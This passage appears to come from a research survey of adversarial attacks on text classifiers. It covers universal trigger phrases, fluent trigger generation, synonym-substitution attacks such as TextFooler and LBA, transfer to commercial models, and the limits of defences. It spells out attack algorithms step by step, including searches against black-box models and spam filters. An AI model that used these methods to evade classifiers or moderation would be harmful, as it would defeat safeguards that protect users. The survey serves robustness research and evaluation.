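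"Nobody" is the clearest case, since 96% of the SNLI sentences that contain it are labeled "contradiction", according to Verma and Agarwal. Wallace and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label, which is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction. It was also the strongest trigger for making classifiers predict "contradiction", although the trigger search uses the model's gradients and doesn't count words in the data.

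This match could be a coincidence, so the researchers also tested it in reverse. They took words with a high score for contradiction, such as "no", "tv" and "naked", and put them in front of entailed sentences without any search. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%. An attacker with the training data could therefore have found working triggers by counting words. A few triggers for other labels, such as "conspicuous" and "adoptive", have only a weak statistical link to the label they produce, so the explanation is incomplete. In reading comprehension, phrases assembled from the most predictive words did little better than the desired answer alone.

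The same habits explain much of the transfer between models. If "nobody" signals contradiction in the data, any model trained on that data is likely to learn the association. Wallace and colleagues used two classifiers to search for SNLI triggers, then tested the triggers on a third. On entailed sentences, the third classifier's accuracy fell slightly more than that of the other two. Verma and Agarwal found triggers on ESIM, a 2017 design, and tested them on ELECTRA, a newer type of language model that they had trained on SNLI, using random words from the data set as a control.

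| True label | No addition | Random word | Trigger | Trigger, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 92.0% |

For entailment, putting a random word at the front, as in the control, accounts for 19 of the 64 points lost, perhaps because a stray word often adds something that the first sentence doesn't support. The choice of word accounts for the other 45 points.

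Verma and Agarwal think contradictions resist triggers because they tend to contain words that signal contradiction, which a single added word can't outweigh. Wallace and colleagues explain that triggers rarely produce the answer "entailment" because classifiers tend to choose it when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every first sentence.

The last column shows the effect of a short round of extra training on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers. Accuracy recovered almost completely, but the test used the triggers from the original search. A new search on the retrained model might have found others, as in the case of the spam filters. Arockiaraj and colleagues did generate new triggers after each round of training and achieved much less, raising accuracy on attacked reviews from 12% to 48%. The extra training on SNLI also used the original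 labels, so it taught the model that "nobody" in front of a sentence makes no difference, which is not how English works. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*<br>

 (2020) proposes a defence of another kind, honeypots that are meant to catch the triggers such a search produces.

### Universal over what?

Each trigger in these experiments works only on texts with one particular label, which it pushes towards another, so "universal" is an overstatement. "Zoning tapping fiennes" makes positive reviews look negative, so on negative reviews it presumably helps the classifier. If half of all reviews are positive and the trigger leaves the negative ones unaffected, adding it to every review reduces overall accuracy only to about 58%. An attacker who knows the true labels can use the matching trigger for each review and reduce accuracy to 26%. Spammers can choose the right trigger because they know their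 own messages are spam, but the limitation would hamper someone who wanted to disrupt a classifier by adding one phrase to every text.

Even among the positive reviews, 29% kept their correct label despite the trigger. The test reviews also came from the same collection as those used to search for the trigger, so it might have a different effect on film reviews written by other people on another website.

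Triggers transfer unevenly to other models. The data-free trigger of Singla and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9.6% on the classifier they built it on and to 32% on another classifier trained on the same data. In reading comprehension, the phrase for "who" questions succeeded 48% of the time on the original model and 4% on one of the others, while the phrase for "why" questions worked better on that other model than on the original. Building the trigger on two copies of the original model at once usually improved transfer. These models were all trained on the same data set, which is the most favourable case for transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that triggers aimed at chat models transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models.

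The newest evidence comes from *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), which attacked Jev without access to its weights. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a developer's question about a text with a probability for each permitted answer. The search kept the 16 best phrases found so far, made 64 edited versions in each round, and scored each one by the average probability of the wrong answer on ten documents. A phrase could not contain any word that named the subject of the question, so a document about sport was still about sport after the phrase was added.

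For each of nine public data sets, they searched for one phrase and added it to the end of documents not used in the search. The phrases flipped 114 of 264 confident, correct answers (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The share ranged from 10% on AG News to 67% on patents. All of these flips were from "yes" to "no", so the result doesn't show whether such a phrase can flip "no" to "yes".

The developer's question defines Jev's task, so Liu and colleagues also tried each phrase on the other eight data sets, each with a different question. On average, a phrase flipped 18% of the documents. But one phrase, found on full-length scientific papers, flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other data sets, including AG News. The phrase found on AG News flipped only 10% of documents there, so the search had missed a far stronger one. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to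 what a more persistent attacker could achieve, although each of these transfer tests used only 20 documents.

Word order matters in these phrases, unlike in the linear example with its three words. When Liu and colleagues removed or rearranged parts of the phrases, no variant flipped more than 4% of the documents in total. Jev apparently responds to the phrase as a whole, so a defender can't find such triggers by listing words with suspicious weights. Song and colleagues had already shown that triggers can be made of fairly ordinary English, and other researchers have found fixed phrases that raise the scores language models give as graders.

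Transfer between tasks also weakens defences that monitor queries. An attacker can open an account with the same vendor, set up a harmless task and search for a trigger phrase there. The target company would see none of the test messages before the attack.

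## Triggers that read like ordinary English

A filter that counts rare words would catch the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". If an attacker banned rare words from the search, it would return common words in a meaningless order, because it picks each word for its effect on the classifier, regardless of whether it fits the next one. Song and colleagues therefore searched among phrases that a text generator could produce instead of choosing individual words.

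### Steering a phrase generator

One attack generates triggers with an adversarially regularized autoencoder, a neural network already trained on about a billion words of text. Its encoder compresses sentences into vectors, and its decoder turns vectors back into words. A third part, the generator, converts random noise into vectors that resemble those of real sentences, and the decoder turns these vectors into new phrases. Because the noise is a list of numbers, the attacker can adjust it by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words.

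The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker draws random noise, n₀, and turns it into a phrase.
2. The attacker puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts that share a label and computes the classifier's loss for that label.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for each number in the noise. The decoder's final choice of a word has no slope, so the attack uses a smooth approximation there.
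4. The attacker moves the noise in the direction that raises the loss. If it ends up more than a fixed distance from n₀, the attacker pulls it back to that distance.
5. The attacker generates a new phrase from the adjusted noise and repeats steps 2 to 4, 1,000 times in all.

Limiting the noise to a fixed distance from its starting point keeps the phrase fluent, because the decoder produces gibberish from noise far outside the range it was trained on. If the limit is too small, the search can reach few phrases and finds only weak triggers. Song and colleagues tried limits between 2 and 50 and chose 10. With that limit, if the noise had only two numbers and started at (0, 0), a step that ended at (9, 12), a distance of 15, would be pulled back to (6, 8).

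They ran the search from 256 random starting points and kept the candidate with the lowest value of

accuracy under attack + 0.05 × language-model loss.

The loss in the second term is the average negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives each token of the phrase. A candidate that leaves accuracy at 10% and has a loss of 8 scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. A candidate that leaves accuracy at 15% and has a loss of 6 is better, because it scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

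This last step makes the triggers much more fluent and only slightly weaker. With eight-word triggers for film reviews, choosing by accuracy alone would have lowered accuracy by less than one more percentage point, but made the triggers' perplexity seven to nine times as high. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, strength and fluency were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08), so an attacker with enough candidates can find one that has both. Even so, the trigger chosen for negative reviews, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", is not quite grammatical English.

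### The price of fluency

Song and colleagues compared their triggers with those found by the original word-by-word search. Both searches avoided a list of sentiment words, and the target classifier was a recurrent network trained on SST. The last two columns show the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Texts attacked | Words added | Fluent trigger | Word-by-word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews (89.00% before) | 3 | 43.01% | 18.92% |
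| | 5 | 25.85% | 10.67% |
| | 8 | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative reviews (82.57% before) | 3 | 19.96% | 9.10% |
| | 5 | 17.11% | 5.26% |
| | 8 | 8.55% | 2.85% |

At eight words, the difference on negative reviews is small, 8.55% against 2.85%. But a fluent trigger needs eight words to do about as much damage as three nonsensical ones. *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) gives the average length of an SST sentence as 17 words, so an eight-word trigger makes up about a third of the classifier's input.

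The comparison may exaggerate how much effectiveness a trigger loses by being fluent, because the list of forbidden words was incomplete. The word-by-word search returned "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews, and "riveting" is plain praise. Some of the search's advantage may come from words like this.

The gradient makes the attack much stronger on film reviews. Song and colleagues generated 256 random phrases and kept the most damaging one. With eight words, this phrase left accuracy on negative reviews at 39.69%, compared with 8.55% for the full attack. On SNLI's entailed sentence pairs, however, the best random three-word phrase cut accuracy to 0.09%, about as low as the full attack's 0.06%.

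We can learn little about the classifier from that result, because the full attack's trigger, "he was jailed", changes the right answer, as "nobody" does. This problem is largely absent for contradiction examples, where accuracy fell from 79.83% to 54.56% with a three-word trigger and to 26.78% with an eight-word one.

The film-review triggers also worked on classifiers that were not used in the search. Song and colleagues built the triggers using a recurrent network, then tested them on a BERT classifier they had trained on SST. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on positive reviews, to about 79%, and by 51 points on negative ones, to about 40%. On a recurrent network trained on the much longer IMDB reviews, the drops were 29 and 18 points, respectively. An attacker without access to the target classifier could therefore expect some success, but the amount varies too much to predict.

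### Other ways to write a fluent trigger

Zhang and colleagues generate triggers with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They start with a row of blanks, then repeatedly pick a position at random and use BERT to propose a word that suits its neighbours. A decision rule based on the target classifier's loss and accuracy determines whether the new word replaces the old one. The resulting triggers fooled a recurrent network on 80.1% of positive and 74.0% of negative SST reviews, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for the word-by-word search. On IMDB, both rates were about 50%. Some of these triggers contain obvious sentiment words, though. One for negative IMDB reviews includes "absolutely amazing enjoyable", which a classifier should count as praise.

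Atanasova and colleagues went further and gave GPT-2 a piece of evidence and five trigger words, from which it wrote a whole new claim containing at least one of the words. A separate model then discarded claims that did not seem to have the intended relation to the evidence. One surviving claim, "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", would not look suspicious to a reader and only shortens its evidence, yet the fact-checking classifier got it wrong.

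The classifier's average F1 was 0.866 on the original claims and 0.635 on 156 claims written around the meaning-preserving triggers. But the generated claims often did not have the intended label. The generator's F1 against human annotation was only about 0.6, so an attacker would have to check the claims by hand. The attack also loses the main convenience of a universal trigger, because every piece of evidence needs its own sentence.

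A later method, *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024), adapts the word-by-word search to classifiers that fill in a blank. Such a classifier might add "It was ___." to a review and take "good" or "bad" as the label. The search runs on the underlying language model and uses general text, with no data from the classification task. A term in the loss favors tokens that are likely to follow the ones before them. With five tokens and the best setting for each data set, the attack success rate exceeded 70% on all six data sets. The triggers look like stray text from a web page, as in "Related Articles Sega Console Controller". ChatGPT usually judged them more natural than triggers from an older method, but Xu and Wang concede that the triggers fall short on naturalness in human evaluations.

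### What readers notice

Song and colleagues asked crowd workers whether 675 texts seemed natural, with five judgements for each.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine text | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |
| With fluent trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| With word-by-word trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |

Making the triggers fluent roughly doubled the share of attacked texts that passed as natural, but it closed less than half of the gap to genuine text. A moderator who removed every text that one of the workers found unnatural would catch half of the fluent attacks but also delete one in seven genuine texts. The workers earned one cent per judgement, so they probably read quickly, as many website users do, but the question prompted them to look for something odd.

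Fluent triggers do better in direct comparisons. When workers saw a fluent trigger next to a word-by-word one, 78% found the fluent one more natural, but only 61% did when both triggers preceded a real text. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 78.6% to 71.4%, using only 50 pairs. They did not ask about genuine text, so their results show that the BERT triggers seem more natural than gibberish, but not how many readers they would fool.

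Grammar checkers barely distinguished the two kinds of trigger. On the film-review triggers, one checker reported error rates per word of 12.50% for the fluent kind and 15.63% for the other, and a second checker reported 21.88% and 28.13%. Each set contained only 32 words, so the differences are one error and two errors, respectively.

The length of the surrounding text may matter more than the fluency of the trigger. In a test described in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, 78 people spent at least a minute reading a news article and scored its readability from 1 to 10. Adding a three-token trigger from the ordinary search to the end lowered the average score from 8.2 to 7.5 for 100-word articles, but left it at 7.4 for 250-word articles and raised it slightly for 50-word ones. The same trigger reduced a fake-news classifier's accuracy from 75% overall to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake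 ones. The readers weren't asked about tampering, and readable text can still look suspicious. But the scores suggest that attackers need fluent triggers less in long articles than in one-sentence reviews.

### Sentiment words and the true label

In May 2026 Arockiaraj and colleagues presented a simpler way to make triggers "sensible". They kept the original search but accepted only words that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also subtracted a perplexity penalty from the quantity that the search maximizes. The classifier's loss runs from 0 to 5, and the penalty is 0.00005 times the perplexity, so a perplexity of 20,000 subtracts one point and a clumsy phrase with a perplexity of 2,000 loses only 0.1. The penalty therefore eliminates extreme gibberish, and the grammatical patterns are probably the main reason the remaining triggers look sensible.

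The strongest triggers were "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reduced accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91% to 4%, and "wondrously radiant vitality" and similar phrases, which reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. They were more effective than Song and colleagues' triggers of the same length and are better English. But this search could use sentiment words, which earlier researchers had tried to exclude.

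| Three-word trigger | Sentiment words excluded? | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "zoning tapping fiennes" (Wallace and colleagues) | Yes | 86% → 29% |
| "but neither the" (Song and colleagues) | Yes | 89% → 43% |
| "bad bad bad" (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | No | 91% → 38% |
| "irredeemably disgusting garbage" (Arockiaraj and colleagues) | No | 91% → 4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the classifiers differ. But "bad bad bad" is an obvious phrase to try, requires no search, gradient or knowledge of the model, and achieves about three-fifths of the best trigger's drop. It also did slightly better than the fluent phrase that Song and colleagues found with 256 searches. A method that produces "disgusting garbage" should therefore beat "bad bad bad" before it is credited with exposing a hidden weakness, and the relevant gain is the further drop from 38% to 4%.

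Even that gain may not consist of errors, because adding the trigger may change a review's true label. One of the attacked reviews calls a film as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph. If the review starts with "irredeemably disgusting garbage", a reader might dismiss those three words as a glitch and still call the review positive, or take them as the verdict and the rest as sarcasm.

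The reviews on which the trigger failed also suggest that the classifier was responding to meaning. Arockiaraj and colleagues list several that mention a fault before praising the film, such as one that calls a film "frustrating and still oddly likable". They suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to what follows words like "but" and "still". If so, it treated the trigger as another fault mentioned before the praise, much as a person might.

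Human readers could settle whether a trigger changes a text's true label. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, tested this by showing crowd workers only the altered text and asking them to rate its sentiment from 1 to 5. A positive text kept its label if the median rating was above 3. Arockiaraj and colleagues report no human ratings. Song and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues asked people about naturalness, but a natural phrase such as "what disgusting garbage" can still change a review's sentiment. In all this work on film reviews, the only protection for the true label is a list of forbidden words, which omits words like "riveting".

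### Retraining on triggers

Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained a classifier 100 times, each time adding newly found triggers to the training reviews. The retraining took about two hours. Their abstract reports that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but it takes these figures from two different experiments. The 12% is the accuracy on negative reviews attacked with their "sensible" triggers. In the retraining experiment, accuracy on attacked negative reviews rose from 3% to 49%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 82% to 84%. These results are from the best of three settings, the one where every training review carried a trigger. Mixing in the original reviews raised accuracy under attack to only 33%.

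Each round ran a new search, so the classifier can't have reached 0.49 just by memorizing old phrases. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a retrained image classifier correctly labelled 90.8% of altered images of the kind it had trained on, but a new attack fooled it 99% of the time. That attack computed a separate change for each image, whereas a universal trigger has to work on many texts, which may be why retraining helped more here.

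But a new three-word phrase still made the retrained classifier misclassify about half of the negative reviews, and a better search might do more damage. The test used the original word-by-word search, which was not always the strongest. On positive reviews, its trigger had cut accuracy to 9%, while the filtered search's trigger had cut it to 4%. The experiment also did not cover attacks on positive reviews, and accuracy fluctuated considerably from round to round. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* reports a similar weakness in a detector trained on triggers that researchers found by attacking their own SST classifier. When the attacker skipped the 20 best candidates at each step, the detector caught only 36% of the attacks if the classifier was a recurrent network, compared with 83% if it was BERT.

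As with "nobody" on SNLI, retraining could also teach the classifier something false, in this case to ignore open praise at the start of a review. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured a similar side effect on sentence pairs. They trained BERT on texts with random synonym swaps, which cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 37% to 11% but made the model worse at detecting real changes of meaning. When an attacker replaced a word with its opposite, BERT wrongly kept its old answer in 63% of cases, up from 57%, and RoBERTa, a related model, did so in 67%, up from 56%. A different training method, which uses actual attacks, caused no clear rise, so the side effect is avoidable. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not check for it. To do so, they would have needed reviews whose opening words do determine the verdict.

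## Synonym substitution, and whether it keeps the meaning

In a synonym substitution attack, the attacker replaces some of a text's words with words of similar meaning until the classifier's output changes. The attacker chooses substitutions separately for each text, so there is no repeated phrase for an operator to search for. Published success rates often exceed 80%, but they don't measure whether the new words mean the same as the old ones.

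### How TextFooler chooses its words

Researchers often compare new attacks with TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the classifier's confidence scores and works as follows:

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts as well.
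2. The attacker ranks the words by this score and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the highest-ranked word, the attacker looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings made for finding synonyms, and discards any that are not similar enough.
4. The attacker also discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the vector of the surrounding text too much.
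5. The attacker tries the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them flips the label, the attacker keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier labels "a dull and clumsy film" negative with 95% confidence (all numbers in this example are invented). Its confidence falls to 70% without "dull", 80% without "clumsy" and 94% without "film", so the attacker starts with "dull". The filters leave three candidates, and the classifier's confidence is 96% with "boring", 93% with "tedious" and 61% with "muted". None flips the label, so the attacker keeps "muted", which lowers the confidence most. For "clumsy", the candidates "awkward", "ungainly" and "unrefined" give 54%, 45% and 38%. The last two flip the label, and the attacker chooses "ungainly" because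 it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The classifier labels the result, "a muted and ungainly film", positive. The attack takes 12 queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and six for the candidates.

"Boring" and "tedious" are the best synonyms for "dull", but the search rejected them because the classifier still labeled the text correctly with either one. The search selects words that make the classifier fail. These are often poor synonyms, and only the filters limit how poor they can be.

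Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers trained on several data sets, including MR and Yelp. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, much like SST, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
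| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The ranking step is essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on AG News fell only to 80.8%.

Other attacks get their candidate words from other sources. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares four of them. PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") takes candidates from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense, and has no similarity filter. BAE takes 50 suggestions from BERT and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 out of 1. BERT-Attack also uses BERT's suggestions but requires a similarity of only 0.2.

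Against the same AG News classifier, TextFooler succeeded 85% of the time, BERT-Attack 79%, PWWS 65% and BAE 14%. BERT-Attack and BAE differ mainly in their filters, so a high success rate may be due more to a loose filter than to a clever search. Candidate words drawn from BERT can also fit a sentence but change its meaning. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, BAE turned a "powerful" piece of film-making into a "short" one.

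### Attacks from 2026

Many services return only a label and charge for queries or limit them. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for these conditions. Like other label-only attacks, it first flips the label with crude changes, in this case random swaps, and then repairs the text. At each step it proposes a different synonym for one of the altered words and scores the proposal by how fluent and similar to the original the text would be, and by how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. It is more likely to send higher-scoring proposals to the classifier but sometimes sends lower-scoring ones, so it can revisit words that a step-by-step method would have fixed permanently.

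LBA fooled BERT 94% of the time on MR sentences, with at most 100 queries per sentence, and 86% of the time on AG News items, with at most 200. Within the same limits, TextFooler's rates were 52% and 36%, even though it had access to confidence scores. LBA's high rates come from its random start, which the older label-only methods in the comparison also use. Its own search reduces the number of words changed, to 12% in MR sentences, compared with 16% for the best of those methods. LBA also fooled GPT-4o, used as a classifier, on about 72% of MR sentences with 50 queries and about 51% of Yelp reviews with 200.

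An attacker can also search entirely on substitute models, though TextFooler's results transferred poorly. Two other classifiers were still 84% and 85% accurate on the IMDB reviews it altered to fool BERT. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four substitutes at once and repeats the search with different weightings, so that the results don't all depend on the same model. Each search changes more words than the limit allows, then restores the ones that matter least. The attacker ranks the finished texts by how well they would still fool the substitutes after further small changes, because a text that barely fools the substitutes may fail on the target.

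The attacker then queries the target with up to ten finished texts and needs only one to succeed. The method fooled BERT on 93% of Yelp reviews and 99% of IMDB reviews. In a test on 100 Yelp reviews, it also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service 75% of the time and Alibaba's 64% of the time.

GAversary, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, uses evolutionary search. It maintains a population of lists of word swaps for the same text and favours lists that bring the classifier closer to an error. It creates a new list by drawing swaps at random from two existing lists and adding another. This can find swaps that work only in combination. Replacements must suit the neighbouring words, but the attack sets no minimum for similarity to the original. On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84% to 20%, while BAE reduced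 it to 36%. But GAversary changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE, and used twice as many queries.

| Attack on BERT | What the attacker sees | Success on MR | Success on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (2019) | Confidence scores | 87% with 166 queries | 87% with 357 queries |
| GAversary (2026) | Confidence scores | 77% with 133 queries | 23% with 218 queries |
| LBA (2026) | Label only | 94% with at most 100 queries | 86% with at most 200 queries |
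| SEP-Attack (2026) | Label only | 70% with at most 10 queries | 59% with at most 10 queries |

The rates for TextFooler and GAversary are calculated from the reported accuracies. The BERT classifiers and the limits on changes differ from row to row, so small differences between the rates mean little. The drop in queries is clearer, and it matters for defences that detect long series of similar requests.

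### Similar vectors, same meaning, same label

Most of these attacks use embeddings to check whether the altered text keeps the original's meaning. An encoder turns both texts into vectors, and cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

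TextFooler compares the 15-word window around a swap before and after, and requires a similarity of at least 0.878. Suppose an encoder averaged the vectors of those 15 words, and that the vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another. Replacing one word with any unrelated word would give a similarity of 14/15, or about 0.93, so even a nonsensical swap would pass.

Real encoders do more than take an average, but they have a similar weakness. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced between one and ten words in news items and used TextFooler's encoder to measure how similar the results were to the originals. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score mostly stayed above 0.80.

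*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from TextFooler. In the original review, the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The swaps passed the similarity filter, but a reader who could make sense of the new sentence would probably call it negative, as the classifier did.

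Whether the label survives a substitution depends on the task, so even a perfect test of meaning would not settle it. A sentence saying that a kid in a red hat is running implies that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running". Jin and colleagues list replacing "kid" with "girl" among TextFooler's possible errors, although the swap would hardly matter in a film review. An attack called A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a report on the US Senate, which made the report false but left its topic the same. Morris and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

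### What human readers made of the swaps

Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 MR sentences, and the labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. For SNLI, they agreed 85% of the time. The judges also rated how similar each altered sentence was to its original, and the average for MR was 0.91 out of 1.

Morris and colleagues object to asking people whether two texts are similar, because people may say yes just because the texts share most of their words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". For half of the texts, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original.

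They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and rejected any swap that the grammar checker flagged. With these stricter filters, the attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply.

| Texts | Success with original filters | Success with strict filters | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
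|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Removing only the word-similarity limit brought the success rate on MR back up to 53%, which means many of the original successes depended on loose synonyms. A better search method, an evolutionary one, raised the rate under the strict filters only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

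Some of the remaining successful attacks expose clear classifier errors. In one review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, replacing "film" with "films" changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

The rates measured under the strict filters could still be too low or too high. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores, which those filters would have blocked. The grammar filter also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, the filter's checker reported only 0.97 errors per item.

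Hauser and colleagues estimated how many attacks preserve the meaning completely. For each of four attacks, they showed crowd workers 100 swaps in context, with the changed word highlighted, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

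An attack usually makes several swaps, and they counted it as valid only if every one of them was. If v is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i swaps, the estimated share of valid attacks is

p(1)·v + p(2)·v² + p(3)·v³ + …

With v = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it swaps one word, 5.8% if it swaps two, and 1.4% if it swaps three. Over all the attacks, the paper estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's and 1% of BAE's were valid, hence its claim that 96% to 99% don't preserve meaning.

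The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes it overestimate how many altered texts keep their meaning, since readers are less forgiving of a sentence with several odd words. But good swaps may also cluster, because some texts contain many words with close synonyms, and the formula would then underestimate that number. The low ratings for individual swaps are therefore firmer evidence than the 96% to 99% estimate.

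They also found a flaw in how TextFooler applies its sentence filter. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp, with the thresholds unchanged.

Chiang and Lee studied where the bad swaps come from. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for it. PWWS doesn't distinguish between these senses, so it can change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS swapped in AG News items, about 20% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense and 75% with synonyms in some other sense. The other methods did worse. Among 30 candidates, those from the embeddings that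 TextFooler uses included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and those from BERT included 0.08 to 0.14.

These counts rely on software to identify each word's sense and on WordNet to list every acceptable replacement. WordNet can miss fair substitutes, so some of the rejected swaps were probably harmless.

Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected most of the altered reviews and also identified 52% of the words that an attack had changed. Bad synonyms can therefore reveal an attack even to readers who have no original for comparison.

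### Lost meaning, surviving label

A reader can recognise a bad review even when several of its details no longer make sense. That would explain how people still gave 92% of Jin and colleagues' film reviews the same label, even if nearly all attacks damage the meaning. The second premise of the argument is about the label, so the 96% to 99% figure doesn't refute it.

Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found that people classified altered IMDB reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Both later helped write *BERT is Robust!*, which is much more critical of how well synonym substitution preserves meaning.

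Among the 2026 attacks, LBA has the most useful human test. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered IMDB reviews and 50 altered MR sentences. They gave the original label 90.6% of the time for the reviews but only 70.4% for the sentences. A long review usually contains other evidence of the writer's opinion, but a 20-word sentence may express that opinion in only one or two words, so a single bad swap can remove it.

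Multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of altered texts that kept their label gives a rough estimate of how often an attack both fools the classifier and preserves the label. The result is about 66% for MR (94% × 70%) and about 80% for IMDB (89% × 91%). These estimates assume that the 50 texts were typical. Guo and colleagues also don't report how well the volunteers did on the unaltered texts, so ordinary disagreement about film reviews may explain some of the changed labels. Even so, the label is preserved often enough for the attack to expose a weakness, particularly in classifiers of long texts.

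Other recent papers provide less evidence about whether their attacks preserve meaning. *SEP-Attack* measures only success rates, and the GAversary paper relies on similarity scores and selected examples. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, base their claim to preserve meaning on automatic similarity scores of 0.93 to 0.96, but the experiments with opposites show that such scores are weak evidence.

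People can also write such attacks by hand. Crowd workers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) fooled a classifier in about half of their attempts. According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), they used more common words than the automated attacks did, and their replacements were closer in meaning to the original words than those of most automated attacks. But when attacks also had to preserve the text's sentiment, grammar and naturalness, people did no better than software.

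### How much meaning a spammer needs

A spammer could argue that these tests hardly matter, because a message only has to be readable. Morris and colleagues accept this argument for some attacks, such as distributing pirated PDFs. Changing "great" to "gargantuan", as TextFooler did in one film review, would also make little difference to a spam message. The message's true label is also harder to change than a film review's, because spam with strange adjectives is still spam.

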